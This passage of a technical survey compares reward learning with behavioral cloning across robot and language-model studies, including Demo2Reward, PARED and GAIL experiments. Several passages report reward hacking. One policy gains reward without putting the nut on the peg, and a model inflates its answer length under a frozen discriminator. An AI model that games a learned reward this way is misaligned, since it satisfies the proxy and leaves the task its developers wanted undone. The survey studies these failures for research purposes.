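Masks can also remove information that the user cares about but did not mention. Suppose the user says "stay away from the laptop" but, while demonstrating, also keeps the cup away from the colleague. An accurate mask for those words marks the colleague's position as irrelevant, so the penalty trains the reward to ignore it.

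Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that if a user's demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the user was concentrating on something else. Their method looks for task-relevant features that vary more than they would if the user were controlling them. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations.

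They tested this request with 12 people and a real robot arm. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. New demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and demonstrations given after watching the robot's current behavior made it worse by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the result supports making the request, but the study did not test whether the robot can identify the right feature itself.

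A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), asks people to compare paths instead of recording new ones. It chooses comparisons that involve the uncertain features and tells the person which features to consider. Both changes improved the learned reward, especially when the robot could ask only a few questions.

### Demo2Reward: rewriting the instruction for the reward model

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to rewrite the instruction for a pretrained vision-language model that serves as the reward. The model receives five frames of a robot video and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its weights never change, so only changing the instruction can correct it.

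Their method, Demo2Reward, uses three demonstrations of each simulated task, with a label on every frame for whether the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration after every frame, so a 100-frame video gives 100 clips. The clips that end before the task is complete serve as negative examples. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some of the misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it has a higher score,

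true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority.

For the task of putting a can in a container, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749, and the best rewrite scored 1 + 0.00688 = 1.00688. An instruction that makes the model reject everything would score exactly 1. Using only successes allows the opposite failure, rewarding everything. The search rarely recovers once it finds an instruction that rejects everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times, with 100 proposals each, and keep the best result.

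The table gives the effect on four tasks, in percent of clips:

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | True positives before | True positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |

Only the can task had many false positives to remove, but even a low false-positive rate can be harmful. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on the original instruction for the second task, the policy collected more and more reward without ever putting the nut on the peg. The reward model rewarded 5.3 percent of unfinished clips and only 0.6 percent of finished ones.

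These error rates may be too optimistic because they come from the same clips that Demo2Reward used to choose the wording. Training new policies is a better test. On four Meta-World tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40 percent. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, ten demonstrations were enough to produce an instruction that worked about as well as a programmed reward. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction, though that comparison covers one task and three training runs.

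### Instructions that work without being accurate

Many of the rewrites add useful detail, such as requiring the robot to let go of the can, but others are wrong. For example, the best instruction for the stick task refers to a "red stick", although the stick is blue. Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to visual artifacts around the gripper, and suggest that the wording matches how the model represents the scene.

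Another rewrite, for closing a box, requires the robot to lift the box off the table, which the original task does not mention. A rewrite for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot near the spout. The simulator shows this dot, but a real kitchen would not have it.

A rewrite can also lose part of the task. The original instruction for the can task describes four containers and requires the can to go into "its corresponding container", but the rewrite allows any compartment. None of the demonstrations ended with the can in the wrong place, so dropping this requirement did not lower the score.

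Masked IRL's clarified instructions are short statements that a user can check. In Demo2Reward, correcting "red stick" to "blue stick" might make the reward worse, because the wording may be tuned to the model's errors. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their instructions may overfit the demonstrations if visual conditions change. Wording tuned to one model's errors may also fail with another model.

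## 2024–2026: Reward learning compared with copying from the same examples

Learning a reward takes more work than cloning because the agent must then practice or plan. The usual argument for the extra work is that a cloned policy's mistakes build up over a long task, but recent theory has weakened that argument.

### How fast a cloned policy's errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic argument. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the task takes T steps. One mistake can put the policy in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. The mistake can happen at any of T steps and can cost up to T, so

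extra cost ≤ T²ε.

For a robot that makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps, the bound is 10 bad steps on a 100-step task and 40 on a 200-step task. On some tasks, the number of bad steps does grow this fast.

Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the situations that the learner reaches. The extra loss is then about uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the bound for the 200-step task falls to 0.6. But some mistakes are irreversible, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the T² growth, even if it can query the expert.

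Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add three assumptions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- Some setting of the policy's weights reproduces the expert exactly.
- The policy uses the same weights at every step.

They then prove that cloning with the usual log loss satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

expert's return − policy's return ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

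Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the largest possible total reward. The task length, T, does not appear directly in the bound. If the agent earns 1 for completing an instruction and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T.

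The proof bounds the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run, whereas the classic argument adds up a separate chance of error for every step. A run loses nothing if the policy always agrees with the expert, and at most R otherwise. The log loss directly limits the chance of any disagreement, because the log-probabilities of the actions add up to the log-probability of the whole demonstration.

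Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. With returns scaled to the length of the run, the gap between policy and expert did not grow as runs got longer.

People are less consistent than these experts. If the expert's actions vary, the error bound shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number needed can then grow with the square of the task's length if every step is rewarded, but it still does not depend on length if only success is rewarded.

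The new bound assumes that the policy can reproduce the expert, which is the assumption most likely to fail in instruction following. In Fu and colleagues' houses, a planner with a complete map produced the demonstrations, while the cloned policy had only its current view. No setting of the policy's weights could have matched the planner's choice of door, so the bound does not cover that experiment. The bound also does not rule out an advantage for reward learning. Foster and colleagues note that other work has shown that errors grow more slowly for IRL when the learner knows the dynamics or can practice.

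### When behavior is easier to judge than to produce

Even if errors don't compound, a reward may take fewer examples to learn than a policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility with language models that write summaries. They used preference data, which mark the better of two summaries, but say that similar arguments apply to demonstrations.

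There is good reason to doubt that a reward model should help, because it contains no information about human preferences beyond what is in the data, and the summaries a policy writes during practice add no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that learning a reward and then optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of functions and training finds the optimum.

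They prove a related result for demonstrations. It concerns a variant of SPIN, a method that raises the probability of the expert's answers and lowers the probability of the model's own. On average, the lowering has no effect, because the probabilities of all possible answers τ sum to 1:

Σ_τ π(τ) ∇log π(τ) = Σ_τ ∇π(τ) = ∇1 = 0.

The average update is therefore the same as in cloning. Contrasting the expert with the learner adds nothing in this case, where the score comes from the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model.

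In experiments, however, the two-stage method produced better summaries. Swamy and colleagues used the same preferences, starting model and optimizer for both methods. They trained one policy directly on the preferences. For the other, they first trained a reward model on the preferences, then had the policy generate 25 summaries for each prompt and trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest.

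They tested several explanations and found most insufficient. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for practice barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make training easier. The remaining explanation requires that the reward be simpler than the best policy and that training can learn simple functions from fewer examples. The first stage then finds a simple reward, and the second need only consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In a maze, for example, a few successful routes may be enough to teach a model what success looks like, but a policy needs to learn the right direction at every junction.

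A reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. This supports, but does not prove, the explanation that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

Ng and Russell made the same argument for IRL in 2000. The argument works well for an instruction like "go to the fruit bowl", where the test for success is simple and the route may be long. It is less convincing for "turn left, walk down the hallway", because checking the route requires nearly the same knowledge as following it.

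### Robots: more practice or more demonstrations

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, compared using robot time to record more demonstrations with using it to practice with a learned reward. They used the same demonstrations to train PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, both to copy the actions and to predict how many steps remained until the instruction was fulfilled. The recordings supply this number for every frame.

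Let d(o, c) be the predicted number of remaining steps. During practice, a frozen copy of the model gives the reward

r = d(oₜ, c) − d(oₜ₊₁, c).

If the prediction falls from 40 to 38, the reward is 2. If the robot drops a peg it was about to insert and the prediction jumps from 5 to 60, the reward is −55. A run counts as a success when the prediction falls to a small threshold. This rule proved more reliable than also training the model to classify success directly.

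The method needs no failed runs, because a constant prediction does not fit the demonstrations. Training on successful recordings that include a fumble and a recovery can also make the prediction rise after a mistake.

The reward has a close connection to shaping. If each step before success costs 1, then V = −d is the demonstrator's expected return, and

r = V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ) = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)].

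The part in brackets is a shaping term, which does not change the best policy. The rest of the reward favors situations from which the demonstrator would finish quickly. A policy can therefore become faster than the demonstrator, but the reward encourages it to stay in situations the demonstrator handled well.

The main task was to push colored blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The table gives success rates in percent:

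| Setting | Cloning on a small dataset | The same, then practice | Cloning on a larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 45 | 75 | 60, with 8 times the data |
| Real robots | about 62–63 | about 87–88 | about 62–63, with 4 times the data |

On the real robots, quadrupling the demonstrations hardly changed the cloned policy's success rate. Practice raised it by about 25 percentage points, with about 3 percent as many episodes as the full dataset has for this kind of task.

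Each real-robot experiment took about 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched all the robots, returned fallen blocks and shuffled the tables every few minutes, whereas recording demonstrations takes one person per robot. Practice also took a lot of computing power, equivalent to 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the policy and eight more for the reward and success checks.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested a simulated two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a socket. Training with 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice runs gave better results than cloning 10,000 demonstrations. The reward for the practice runs was not entirely learned. The cameras could not show whether the peg was fully in, so the simulator added a bonus when it was.

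In these results, robot time was better spent on practice than on collecting more demonstrations. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the learned reward, because no policy practiced with a different signal, such as a person marking successes. The quality of the reward did matter, since practice helped less when the reward model had not been pretrained on images and text together. When the reward model started from random weights, practice on the smaller datasets brought little improvement.

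The reward also worked on an object absent from the demonstrations. The researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which spins if pushed in the wrong place. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from 63 to 85 percent. In another test, a reward learned from real camera images raised success in the simulator from 22 to 59 percent, about the same as cloning trained on 80 percent of the simulator's own demonstrations.

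With a frozen reward, success can fall again if practice continues too long, so a developer needs some other measure of success to know when to stop. The reward's predictions may also be wrong for failures far from anything in the demonstrations. Tian and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model's accuracy limits how much it can improve a policy.

### Language models: reference answers as demonstrations

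For a language model, a prompt is the instruction and a reference answer is the demonstration. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is an action, and the text so far is the state. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers is therefore behavioral cloning. Practice is easier for a language model than for a robot, because the model only has to generate more answers.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a method called PARED to learn a reward from paired instructions and demonstrations. PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the answer's length. A discriminator D uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to separate reference answers from the model's own. The reward is log D. Because D has only 44 weights and a constant,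 a developer can inspect what it rewards.

During training, PARED repeatedly refits D to the model's recent answers, giving half the weight to the original data. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

In the main test, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 reference answers, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3-4B. They also trained Qwen on a different set of prompts, UltraFeedback, with answers by DeepSeek-V3.2. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, leaving out ties:

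| Model and data | Fine-tuning | PARED alone | Fine-tuning, then PARED | Fine-tuning, then the two scores as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 answers | 79.0 | 72.1 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen, 500 answers | 57.9 | 64.6 | 65.5 | not reported |
| Gemma, 4,000 answers | 50.1 | 51.7 | 61.8 | 75.9 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback, 4,000 answers | 56.1 | 71.7 | 66.6 | not reported |

Adding PARED after fine-tuning improved on fine-tuning alone in every row. With 500 reference answers, PARED without fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning, but with 4,000 it did worse, as expected if a simple reward takes fewer examples to learn. On UltraFeedback, however, PARED also did better with 4,000.

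PARED uses a 27-billion-parameter model to score helpfulness and harmlessness, which fine-tuning does not. To test how much of PARED's result comes from this model, the last column uses the average of the two scores as the reward and ignores the reference answers at that stage. After fine-tuning, this did much worse than PARED for Qwen, so the reference answers mattered there, but much better for Gemma. Without fine-tuning, Qwen reached 72.4 percent with the scores alone and 72.1 percent with PARED, so there is no sign that learning from the reference answers helped in that case. The test with 500 answers did not include a scores-only comparison.

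A discriminator that recognizes expert answers is not necessarily good at ranking a model's answers. In another experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators to tell reference answers from those of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The discriminators ranked a reference answer above a model answer 83 percent of the time for adults and 91 percent for children. But when they picked the best of 16 answers by the model, their choice beat a random alternative only 58 percent of the time. The 16 answers were often similar, which probably limited how much choosing among them could help.

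### What can go wrong with chosen features

Length was the most obviously risky of PARED's eight features. The initial discriminator gave longer answers higher scores. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on its reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the reference answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked a reference answer above the model's only 8 percent of the time. The model's win rate fell from 79.0 to 58.1 percent.

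With a refitted discriminator, answers averaged about 648 tokens at the end of training, and the win rate was 85.8 percent. Leaving length out of the features gave nearly as high a win rate, 83.7 percent with a frozen discriminator and 84.6 percent with a refitted one.

Refitting cannot recover what the features leave out. Two answers with the same eight feature values receive the same reward, even if only one has the tone of the reference answers.

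When PARED followed fine-tuning, the overall distance between the model's answers and the reference answers, measured on the eight features, grew in all three setups with 4,000 answers. A higher win rate therefore does not mean that the model has become more like the reference answers. Some of the improvement may reflect the judging model's bias toward, for example, a certain style or longer answers. Language models also wrote the reference answers, so the results do not show how well PARED learns from people.

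### A discriminator that found the right feature and still failed

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested imitation learning on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move pegs with magnets to knock a ball into a goal. There are no instructions, so the discriminator only has to recognize good play.

They trained a policy with GAIL, then varied only the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball. But its output D fell only from about 0.52 to 0.50, which lowered the reward −log(1 − D) only from 0.74 to 0.69. The policy did not learn to follow the ball and stayed near the center.

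The small difference may not be the cause, because the discriminator may have relied on speed instead of position, as Sohm and colleagues point out. The expert never moved faster than 0.2 meters per second in either direction, while the GAIL policy could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65 percent of steps. Speed alone should separate the two almost perfectly, yet the discriminator's accuracy was only 55 to 60 percent, possibly because the researchers paused its training whenever it became too good at recognizing the policy's moves.

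Increasing the cloning data from 80,000 to 5 million time steps made the cloned policy better at predicting the expert's moves but no better at the game. Sohm and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. But they also report hiding all velocities from the policy during cloning. If so, the policy could not tell which way the ball was moving, although the expert could, and more demonstrations would not have supplied that information.

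### When each approach has won

Cloning has done best when demonstrations were plentiful, the learner could perform the recorded actions, and the test resembled the training. With 4,000 reference answers, fine-tuning beat PARED alone in the main test. In Room-to-Room, imitation alone far outperformed practice alone, even with a correct programmed reward for the practice. Cloning is also the practical choice when an agent can't practice or plan.

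A learned reward used without cloning has outperformed cloning mainly when demonstrations were scarce or the environment was new, and the agent could practice or plan easily. LC-RL beat cloning in new houses when it had a map and an exact planner, but not when it relied on ordinary trial and error. PARED alone, using the larger model's scores, beat fine-tuning with 500 reference answers.

The most consistent results have come from imitation followed by practice on a learned reward. This combination beat imitation alone in the Playroom, on the block-pushing robots and in all four PARED comparisons, and practice also greatly improved ReWiND's robot policies. It was not always the best option. PARED did better on UltraFeedback without fine-tuning, and for Gemma the two scores were a better reward after fine-tuning than PARED's. The Klask experiments suggest that starting from imitation matters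 most when rewards are rare. When only goals were rewarded, starting from a cloned policy reduced the share of games that ended with a peg in a goal from 34 to 13 percent, although the effect varied widely between training runs. When good play was rewarded frequently, starting from a cloned policy made no detectable difference.

In every comparison where a learned reward did better than cloning, the cloned policy did not also get to practice by, for example, copying its own successful attempts. These comparisons therefore show the value of a learned reward combined with practice or planning, not of the reward alone.
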